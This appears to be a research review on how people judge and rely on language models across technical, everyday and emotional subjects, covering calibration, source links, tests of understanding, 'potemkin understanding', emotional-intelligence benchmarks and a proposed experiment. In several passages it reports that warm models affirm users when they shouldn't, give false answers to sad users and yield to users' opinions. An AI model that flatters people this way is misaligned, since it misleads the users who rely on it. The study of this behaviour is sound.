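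A model could state how uncertain it is. The probability a language model assigns to an answer is an internal measure of its confidence, and in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments it distinguished right from wrong answers much better than people did. On the test described earlier, where guessing scores 50%, the models scored 75% to 78%, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 60%. The explanations left out information about accuracy that the probabilities contained.

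Steyvers and colleagues then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's internal confidence. They kept only the judgements where the two already matched, such as those where a model with low confidence had written "I am not sure". In these cases, people's confidence was closer to the model's accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is the broadest test of any remedy here, covering ten academic subjects and seven trivia topics, but the main results combine the subjects. Participants who thought they knew a subject well were no better at judging the model's answers in it.

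On the academic questions, participants also chose their own answer after reading the model's. Matching the wording improved their judgement but did not make these answers more accurate. People who suspected a mistake usually did not know the right answer. Across these experiments, when they rejected the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right 39% of the time. Stated uncertainty is more useful to someone who can then ask an expert, as the tenant can. This may also explain why *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* lists displaying the AI's uncertainty as having no effect on appropriate reliance, though that entry is based on a single study.

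Sources let users check a chatbot's answers, but only if users open them. Yazan and colleagues put links in the chatbot's answers and a web search button on the page, and used a browser extension to record which pages people visited. Only 1% of the ordinary web pages that participants opened were ones the chatbot had linked to. Some people checked every answer and others never did. Whether people checked depended more on their existing attitudes to chatbots than on the answers. Links may therefore mostly help people who would have checked anyway.

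Checking did not always help either. Participants who consulted another AI source tended to be more accurate, but those who used ordinary web search did not. The researchers picked questions on which online sources conflict and took the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results, so web search may not have helped because people could easily find the same mistake again. The six questions, on finance, geography, law and biology, are too few to show whether sources work better in one subject than another.

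A chatbot could also display its accuracy by subject, for example "right on 80% of questions about tenancy law". In the worked example, users could learn from this that they rely on the model too little in law, but not which algebra answers are wrong. None of these studies tested such labels. The nearest evidence is Biswas and colleagues' experiment with grammar, travel and pictures, in which people revised their beliefs too little even with feedback after every round. A label might work faster, since users would not have to work out the percentage themselves. But it could mislead someone whose question is harder than those in the test, and developers would have to update it with every new model.

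Making the model less personal is easy, but small changes may have little effect, as when Cohn and colleagues replaced "I" with "the system". Yazan and colleagues' neutral chatbot used no emojis or emotional language, yet people still rated its warmth at 4.78 out of 7, compared with 5.66 for the warm version.

Shi and colleagues trained models to vary their style by subject, being direct about mathematics, logic and law, professional about medicine, and warm when offering emotional support. One model resisted users' opinions in only 10% of test cases, up from 4%, and its programming score fell from 43% to 32%. A similar approach that used instructions instead of training worked better for GPT-4o-mini, which kept nearly all of its accuracy in mathematics and achieved its best trivia score. The tests measured the models' answers across many subjects, but not whether people relied on them more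 wisely.

Varying the style also causes a problem when subjects overlap. A father asking about custody after a divorce needs accurate legal information, but he may also need sympathy, and the model would have to choose one tone or change it halfway through. Varying the style could also make people think the model understands feelings better than law, when the only difference is how its developer told it to write.

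Some of the best evidence supports prompting people to check a model's answers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reports positive effects from cognitive forcing, which means designing a system so that people must think before they accept its advice. For example, a homework assistant might require a student to enter her own answer before it shows one. Second opinions also helped. But across the remedies in the review, seven studies reported a positive effect, five a negative one and six no clear effect. The studies covered education, business and leisure, among other areas, but they used different tasks, so they cannot show whether the same prompt works equally well in algebra and law.

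The main drawback of these prompts is the effort they take, and people are more willing to make that effort when a mistake would be serious. Prompts could also do harm in a subject where users already trust the model too little. In the worked example, a warning on every legal answer might lead users to reject even more of the correct ones. It would be better to show the prompt when the model's confidence is low or the stakes are high, as in a question about a drug dose.

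### Judging reliance on emotional advice

All of these measures require someone to know which answers are right. Suppose a woman whose father has died asks a model whether to skip a family party, and it advises her to go for an hour. There may be no right answer, so if she follows the advice, a researcher can record that she relied on the model but can't tell whether she relied on it too much.

Parts of the conversation may still have right answers. If the model also tells her that she can safely drink wine with her sleeping tablets and she believes it, a researcher can count that as over-reliance, because the claim is false. Such mistakes may be especially likely in emotional conversations, since the warm models that Ibrahim and colleagues tested lost the most accuracy when users were sad. Shi and colleagues built a test for this problem by placing factual questions in sad, angry, happy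 or desperate messages. But checking facts is not enough, because a reply with no false statements could still give her terrible advice about her family.

Referral can also have a fairly clear standard. If she mentions thoughts of suicide, the model should direct her to people who can help. Clinicians could read a set of conversations and decide which ones needed a referral, and researchers could then count how often the model missed a needed referral and how often it made an unnecessary one. Unnecessary referrals matter too, because a user who only wanted to talk about a bad day may feel dismissed if the model tells her to see a therapist. This standard can't be used to judge the model's advice about whether she should go to the party.

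Her later wellbeing covers more of what matters, but it is hard to trace to a particular piece of advice because much else in her life affects it. Good advice can also make somebody feel worse at first, for example by leading her to end an unhappy relationship. Researchers can account for the other influences by randomly assigning many people to different kinds of conversation, as in the month-long British experiment, but that method evaluates the whole month of conversations and can't show whether one suggestion about a party was good.

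Her own considered goals are the closest thing to a standard for judging the decision itself. A researcher could ask her beforehand what she wants, for example to stay close to her cousins, and ask some weeks later whether the advice helped. The first question has to come before the conversation because a model that flatters her could change how she describes her goals. Ibrahim and colleagues found early evidence that warm models affirm users more in personal advice, including when they shouldn't. Still, people sometimes change their goals for good reasons, and a helpful conversation may be one.

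False claims and missed referrals can do serious harm and are relatively easy to count, so developers should test for them first. For other decisions, the user's considered goals seem a better guide than average wellbeing, because it is her life and she may reasonably accept some unhappiness to get what she wants. Wellbeing is more useful for finding harm that builds up over many conversations, which she may not notice.

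### Whether feeling understood is a benefit in itself

Some of the value of an emotional conversation may not depend on advice. The grieving woman might feel less alone for an evening because a model replied thoughtfully, just as she might find comfort in a song by someone who never met her. If she feels better and does nothing differently, she does not seem to have over-relied on the model. In Raveendhran and Foulk's experiments, people felt less stress when they believed a supportive message came from an AI. Shi and colleagues point out that a model that is too cold may fail people who want emotional support.

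*Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (Gulati and Oliver, 2026) gives a reason to be cautious about feeling understood by a chatbot. It compares chatbots to skilled salespeople, who make customers feel understood because this lowers their resistance and makes them easier to guide. A chatbot that makes users feel understood can also make them more open to influence, and the company that runs it may want them to keep talking, share personal data or buy something.

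Gulati and Oliver offer an argument rather than an experiment, and the evidence suggests the effect is limited. In the British experiment, the style that made people feel much better understood raised their reported reliance only slightly, and in Su's study emotional trust mattered only for low-risk advice. The comfort can therefore benefit people without inevitably leading them to follow bad advice.

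The danger is greatest when someone who feels understood asks a question that has a right answer. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on examples of people who disagree warmly but honestly, such as skilled therapists. A model trained this way could tell the grieving woman that it makes sense to want a drink tonight, but that she must not have one with her sleeping tablets.

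## Testing understanding across subjects

Whether a model understands a subject and whether people think it does are separate questions. A correct warning to a grieving woman not to drink with her sleeping tablets doesn't show that the model understands grief, or that she thinks it does. Researchers can test understanding by asking the model questions about the subject and marking its answers, but to learn what makes people think it understands, they need to show people replies that differ in controlled ways. User ratings and exam results can't substitute for each other, because an examiner would give full marks to a clumsy but correct proof, while a casual reader might be more impressed by an elegant one with a hidden mistake.

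### Defining a subject by its questions

*Understanding Understanding* (Leyton-Brown and Shoham, 2024) defines a subject as a set of questions, each with some probability of coming up, and a rule that scores every possible answer from 0 to 1. A system understands the subject if its average score reaches a pass mark, such as 0.7, and it almost never gives a ridiculous answer, meaning one that scores 0. "I don't know" also gets a score, which would be very low for 1 + 1 but high for a famous unsolved problem.

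The set of questions depends on whom the tester has in mind, since an arithmetic test for a teenager would not suit a professional mathematician. The set should include natural rewordings of each question, so that a system can't pass by recognising particular phrases.

This definition considers only the answers. Both programs that predict how far an object falls would reach the pass mark, and the table of past measurements (83%) would score higher than the Newtonian formula (76%). Leyton-Brown and Shoham accept this kind of result because they think a concept has no meaning beyond its practical consequences. They also acknowledge that answering questions is not the only sign of understanding. A kind look or an embrace can show that someone understands another person's sorrow.

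### How many questions are enough

Nobody can ask every question about a subject, so the tester has to draw some at random. Suppose each answer is either good or bad, and a model gives bad answers 5% of the time. The chance that it answers n random questions well is 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% when n is 59. If a model answers 59 random questions well, the tester can rule out a failure rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence. A test that allows one bad answer needs 93 questions to support the same conclusion.

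The result applies only to the subject the questions came from. Fifty-nine good answers about algebra are not evidence about how a model handles law or grief, so testing three subjects takes 177 questions. Even then, the 95% confidence applies to each subject separately. A model that really failed 5% of the time in all three would have about a 14% chance of passing at least one test by luck. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 80 questions per subject, or 240 in all.

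Ruling out ridiculous answers is much harder. Leyton-Brown and Shoham consider a limit of roughly one ridiculous answer in 2,000, which would give a model a 95% chance of getting through 100 questions without one. By the same arithmetic, a model would need to answer nearly 6,000 questions without a ridiculous answer to show that it meets this limit. They suggest 10,000 as a rule of thumb. If people mark the answers at $10 each, testing each model on one subject costs $100,000.

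The questions must also resemble those that people actually ask. Results on a random sample of bar exam questions are weak evidence of how a model would answer tenants, who leave out facts and misuse legal terms. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) points out that developers design and train models to do well on published tests, which makes the scores a worse guide to anything else.

The scoring rule can affect results more than the choice of model. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports results on 615 business questions under two rules. Claude Fable 5 scored 88.0% under standard scoring but 50.9% under "complete answer" scoring. With a pass mark of 70%, the same answers would pass only under standard scoring.

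### What explanations add

An explanation can reduce the number of questions needed to test understanding. If a student writes down a correct method for multiplying any two numbers, and uses it, her teacher does not need to test her on thousands of products. Leyton-Brown and Shoham therefore give a system credit for every question its stated method covers.

Suppose half the questions in a subject are multiplication and the model has given a sound method for it. The tester needs to sample only the other half. If the model failed 5% of all questions, it would fail 10% of that half. Ruling this out takes 29 good answers instead of 59, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%.

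The saving depends on the strong assumptions that the model used the method it gave and would use it correctly every time. The method also has to be unambiguous, such as a formula, a piece of code or the name of a lookup table, rather than a persuasive paragraph.

Explanations are therefore most useful in technical subjects. A model can write a program that calculates when a tenant's notice expires, but it has no comparable procedure for deciding what to write to someone whose father has died. In personal conversations, any benefit from explanations would have to come from narrower rules, such as when to refer a person to a doctor.

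### Defining a concept without being able to use it

School exams seem to work with far fewer questions. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that this is because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and also write faulty haikus, so one question can expose the mistake. If a model misunderstands concepts in ways that no person does, it could give the right definition and still be unable to use the concept. The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after Potemkin villages, which were facades with nothing behind them.

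"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, nine ideas from game theory (the mathematics of strategic choices) and 11 psychological biases. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to classify examples of each concept, generate a new example that met certain constraints, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then recognised that the word did not rhyme.

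The table shows how often, on average, the seven models were wrong after defining a concept correctly. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled their classification error rates so that guessing would score 100%, but the table gives the rates before doubling.

| Task | Literary techniques | Game theory | Psychological biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify an example | 27% | 21% | 35% |
| Generate an example | 40% | 71% | 16% |
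| Edit an example | 34% | 42% | 29% |

The models were best at recognising ideas from game theory and worst at producing them, while for psychological biases it was the other way round. If a researcher used only one task, the choice of task could determine which subject the models seemed to understand better.

Differences in marking may explain part of this. In game theory, a computer checked each generated example against exact constraints, such as a rule that every number in a payoff table must be different. For the biases, psychologists judged whether a short text illustrated them, which makes it easier for a nearly correct example to pass. The classification task for biases used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and the majority opinion of three psychologists counted as the right answer. Each model also generated only one example per concept, so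 the 71% comes from about 60 answers.

A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the study did not measure how often people make the same mistakes. Ordinary usage supports the first objection, since Wilkenfeld and colleagues' participants were more willing to say that people knew an explanation than that they understood it. Mancoridis and colleagues partly answer this objection. When they also required a model to classify several examples correctly before crediting it with a concept, its performance on further examples improved only modestly.

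The lack of a human comparison is a bigger problem. The researchers use selected examples to argue that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes, but examples cannot show how often people would make them. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) makes the related complaint that critics give models problems that most people could not reason through flawlessly. Even the LessWrong post accepts that people would probably do better than these models, and treats the results as some evidence that models generalize badly.

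Results for newer models were mixed. The study included three early reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In one test, a model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and later had to say which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, but the reasoning model o3-mini did so less than 2% of the time. In another test, a model that had answered a question correctly wrote related questions and then graded answers to them. o3-mini's grades were wrong or inconsistent with its own answers 33% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-4o.

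These models date from 2024 or early 2025, so their error rates can't be used to judge the models of late 2026. The method is still useful because it tests whether a model can do what the definition it gives implies.

### Recognising feelings and responding to them

Models can also answer direct questions about people's minds correctly but fail to apply the same information. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compared questions about what a character knows or believes with questions that require using that information, such as predicting the character's behaviour. On one test, a Llama model got 99.4% of the first kind right but only 27.5% of the second. On another test the gap never exceeded 8.5 percentage points, and changes to the procedure recovered part of the lost performance. A possible explanation, from the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*,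 is that a model applies its ability to reason about minds only when a question looks like a test of it.

Reasoning does not reliably solve the problem. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), reasoning models scored close to perfect on "strange stories", which test whether a reader notices sarcasm, bluffing and the like. But *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found no consistent advantage for reasoning models. On one difficult test, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 55%, lower than the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3 at 69%, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75%, higher than GPT-4o at 61%.

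The most detailed comparison of emotional skills is by Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*. They gave nine models 480 items in both English and Chinese, covering three areas:

- Perception is identifying an emotion that somebody expresses or hides. In one item, a wife has caught her husband deleting messages from an ex-girlfriend and says, "You guys are chatting so happily, do you want me to avoid it?" The model has to recognise her anger.
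- Cognition includes predicting how someone will feel, choosing a tactful response and judging how serious a suicide risk is.
- Interaction is writing a reply to someone in distress.

The researchers marked perception and cognition against experts' answers. For interaction, another model compared pairs of replies, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, which are used in chess to rank players by wins and losses. The table gives the English results for three of the models.

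| Model | Perception and cognition, % correct | Interaction, Elo rating | Interaction rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.4 | 1041 | 7th of 9 |
| GPT-5 | 53.8 | 949 | 8th of 9 |
| Kimi K2 | 46.9 | 1263 | 1st of 9 |

GPT-5 was second best at identifying and reasoning about emotions but second worst at talking to people about them. In direct comparisons in English, excluding draws, its replies beat Kimi K2's only 1.4% of the time. Lv and colleagues attribute this partly to GPT-5's tendency to acknowledge a feeling briefly and then offer a list of solutions.

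The interaction score combines different skills. GPT-5 ranked last of the nine models for sounding natural in English but second for helping people manage an emotion. Someone who wants a plan for tomorrow morning might prefer it to a model with a much higher overall rating.

Every model scored lower on hidden emotions than on openly expressed ones, and none scored above 38.3% on the hidden ones in English. The task was hard because the models had to choose from 62 emotions, many of them close in meaning, and near misses counted as wrong. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often ordinary people would choose the experts' answer.

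### Marking answers without an answer key

Tests of emotional understanding usually treat the answer experts agree on as correct, but other sensible people can reject that answer. In one item by Lv and colleagues, a bride asks the best man whether he has noticed anything unusual about the groom, who behaved promiscuously at his bachelor party. The experts' answer is to advise her to postpone the wedding if she has serious doubts. Suggesting that she raise her concerns with the groom counts as wrong. A model that chooses this second option may understand the situation at least as well but have different priorities.

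The user is a better judge of whether a model understands her than a panel that has never met her. She may misjudge her own feelings, but she has better evidence about them. *CompanionSim* (2026) uses a graded scale of how a chatbot can validate a user. At a low level, the chatbot accurately reflects what the user has said. At a higher level, it puts into words something the user felt but did not say. To test both, researchers could check reflections against the user's messages, and ask her to write down privately, before the conversation, what she feels and what matters most to her. They could then count how many of the model's guesses match her notes.

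Researchers can also change one fact and see whether the model's reply changes when it should. If the woman who has stopped answering her friends adds that one of them lost a parent last year, a model that understands her situation might suggest writing to that friend first. If she adds that her phone is blue, the model's advice should stay the same.

Everyday questions often have many good answers and some clearly bad ones. Several methods will stop a sandwich going soggy, for example, and anyone who doubts one can try it. The condition about ridiculous answers suits this domain well, because people who disagree about the best packed lunch can still agree that freezing the lettuce is a bad idea. The main difficulty is thinking of the questions. Leyton-Brown and Shoham point out that testers may omit common-sense questions because they seem too obvious. They doubt this is a serious problem,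 since a system without common sense should eventually fail harder questions too. The potemkin results make this argument less reassuring, because models can succeed on questions that seem to require an ability and then fail to show it elsewhere.

Small talk has hardly any answers that a tester can mark right or wrong. The tester can check whether a model contradicts itself or forgets what the other person said, but most of what remains is style.

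This creates a risk that graders will reward fluency. An examiner can mark an algebra answer by checking each step, regardless of the prose, but a grader comparing two sympathetic replies has little to judge except the prose. Lv and colleagues deliberately chose a judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, that penalised replies for being correct but formulaic, and they required long replies to win by a larger margin. These rules may reflect what people like, but they also mean that a model can lose for its style even when it has understood the person. The judge was also one of the nine models being compared, although it did not obviously favour itself, ranking third in Chinese and seventh in English.

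Narrower questions would help researchers test understanding. One item describes a woman whose husband forgot their anniversary a week after reminding a colleague about his own wife's birthday. Researchers could ask whether each reply recognises that contrast, which is probably what hurt her most, instead of asking which reply is more empathetic. They could also have graders mark the same content in plain and fluent wording. If the fluent version gets higher marks for understanding, the graders are partly measuring fluency.

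### What makes a model seem human in different settings

Tests of what people attribute to a model need a record of what the model does to encourage it. Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, measured 14 humanlike behaviours, such as claiming to have emotions or a childhood, showing empathy, and using the word "I". (Lujain Ibrahim also led the study of models trained to be warm.)

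They started with 120 questions likely to draw out these behaviours, such as "What was your favourite thing to do as a child?", and adapted each to eight scenarios in four settings: friendship, life coaching, career development and general planning, such as organising a trip. A language model played the user and exchanged five messages with each of four models released in 2024. Three models, one of which was also being tested, then judged which behaviours appeared in each reply.

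Humanlike behaviour was most common in friendship, followed by life coaching. All four models behaved similarly, mainly showing empathy, affirming the user's feelings and referring to themselves as "I". For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of first appearances came after the opening reply. One humanlike reply also made another more likely, so a test with a single question and answer would miss much of this behaviour.

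The researchers then had 1,101 people talk to Gemini 1.5 Pro for 10 to 20 minutes. Half used a version instructed to behave in a very humanlike way, and half used one instructed to avoid humanlike behavior. On a five-point scale, people rated the first version's humanlikeness at 4.0 and the second's at 3.25. They were also more likely to describe the first version in terms suited to a person.

Together, these results suggest that the subject of a conversation could affect judgments of understanding indirectly, through the model's replies. Conversations about friendship prompt more humanlike replies, and such replies make a model seem more human. But the experiment with people varied the model's behaviour and not the setting, so it can't show whether friendship would still make a difference if the model behaved the same way in every setting. It also measured how humanlike the model seemed,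 not whether people thought it understood.

None of the settings was a technical subject like mathematics, and the list of 14 behaviours may favour emotional ones. It leaves out displays of logical reasoning and references to the model's own thinking, which are both among the 17 humanlike behaviours that *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (2026) identifies. A model that wrote "let me think about this" throughout a proof could therefore appear less humanlike in the results than it would to a user.

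The frequencies are out of date, and *CoMPASS* (2026) stresses that they are not upper limits, because the simulated users did not push the models towards intimacy. It also cites a test of newer models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude 4, in which most replies encouraged companionship. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) looks for 13 of the 14 behaviours in conversations about personal matters and in replies from human supporters, which lets researchers compare the models with people.

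### An experiment to separate subject from fluency

If people think a model understands grief better than algebra, the cause could be the subject, the wording or how good the reply is. An experiment could separate these by combining three subjects with plain or fluent wording and correct or flawed content, which makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 cells. Three examples used earlier show what the content might look like:

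| Subject | Correct content | Flawed content |
|---|---|---|
| Technical: why is the product of two odd numbers odd? | Multiplies 2a + 1 by 2b + 1 correctly and shows that the result is odd | Gets 4ab + 1, which is odd but is not the product |
| Emotional: a bereaved woman has stopped answering her friends | Recognises that replying feels like a demand and asks which friend would be easiest to write to | Responds as if her friends had stopped writing to her |
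| Everyday: how do I stop a sandwich going soggy? | Suggests packing the tomato separately | Suggests salting the tomato and laying it on the bread, which makes it wetter |

The plain and fluent versions should make the same points in the same order and be about equally long and warm. The fluent version would connect its sentences smoothly, while the plain one would be stiff and repetitive but still clear. Before the experiment, readers who aren't taking part in it should confirm that the fluent versions are easier to read and no warmer. Researchers should also tell some readers that a reply contains a mistake and see how often they find it. They can then choose mistakes that are about equally easy to find in each subject. Otherwise, people might seem more impressed by flawed algebra only because they can't follow it.

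Each subject needs several questions, because people might react to the topic of a single question, such as sandwiches, rather than to everyday conversation in general. With ten questions per subject and four versions of each reply, the researchers would need 120 replies. Each participant should read only one, because people carry their opinions of a system from one task to the next. All participants should know that a language model wrote the reply.

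They would then give four separate measures:

- Subject understanding, for example of why the proof works or how grief can affect friendships.
- Personal understanding of the person who asked the question.
- Experience, with a follow-up question about whether the participant means the answer literally.
- Reliance: whether the participant passes the reply on to the person who asked, or gives up part of a small payment to replace it with one from a qualified human.

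Keeping these measures separate avoids the problem in Cox and colleagues' experiment, which combined understanding and trust in one score. Participants face the same decision about whether to rely on the model in every subject, so no topic gives them less opportunity to rely on it.

Each of the first three measures should use several statements, and the researchers need to check that people interpret them the same way in each subject. One person might agree that a model "understands the situation" because it followed the algebra, and another because it sympathised. Factor analysis can show whether the same statements group together, with similar weights, in all three subjects. The researchers should also check whether people who give similar answers overall tend to answer a particular statement differently depending on the subject. Such a statement would make the averages differ even where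 people's opinions of the model are the same, so the researchers should leave it out of the comparison.

Researchers could also ask people to rate how well human characters understand different subjects, using short descriptions like those Wilkenfeld and colleagues used. The characters would know their subjects about equally well. If people rate the character who knows about grief higher than the one who knows algebra, they may be using the scale more generously for grief.

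Different explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| The subject itself changes attribution | Ratings differ between subjects even when wording and correctness are the same |
| People take fluency for understanding | Fluent replies get higher ratings than plain ones in every subject, including when they are flawed |
| People respond to the quality of the content | Correct replies get higher ratings than flawed ones, however they are worded |
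| Fluency matters more in some subjects | The gap between fluent and plain replies is larger in one subject than in another |
| People want the capacity that suits the subject | Attributing experience to the model goes with more reliance in the emotional domain but not in the technical one |

More than one explanation could be right. For example, fluent wording might raise ratings for every subject while people still credit the model with more understanding of algebra than of grief. The last result would also need a follow-up experiment that changes people's beliefs about whether the model can feel, because a correlation can't show that those beliefs affect how much they rely on it.

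If the subject makes a difference, another group could rate the model after seeing only the question. A similar gap in their ratings would mean that people had expectations before reading any reply, as participants in the trivia game seem to have had. A gap that appears only after people read a reply would suggest that they judge equally good answers differently depending on the subject.

With 1,200 participants, each cell would have 100 people. If ratings on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5, the researchers could estimate the difference between two subjects to within about 0.2 points, ignoring variation between questions. But they could estimate how much the effect of fluency differs between two subjects only to within about 0.4 points, because this means comparing four smaller groups. Halving this margin would require four times as many people. A small experiment could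 easily detect an effect of fluency but miss that the effect is larger for grief than for algebra.

Participants would also be judging replies to somebody else, who may need comfort when they do not. A follow-up could let people discuss their own problems over several exchanges, while software keeps the model's warmth and humanlike behaviour similar across subjects. This would reduce control over the content, but it would give people more time to tell whether they feel understood.
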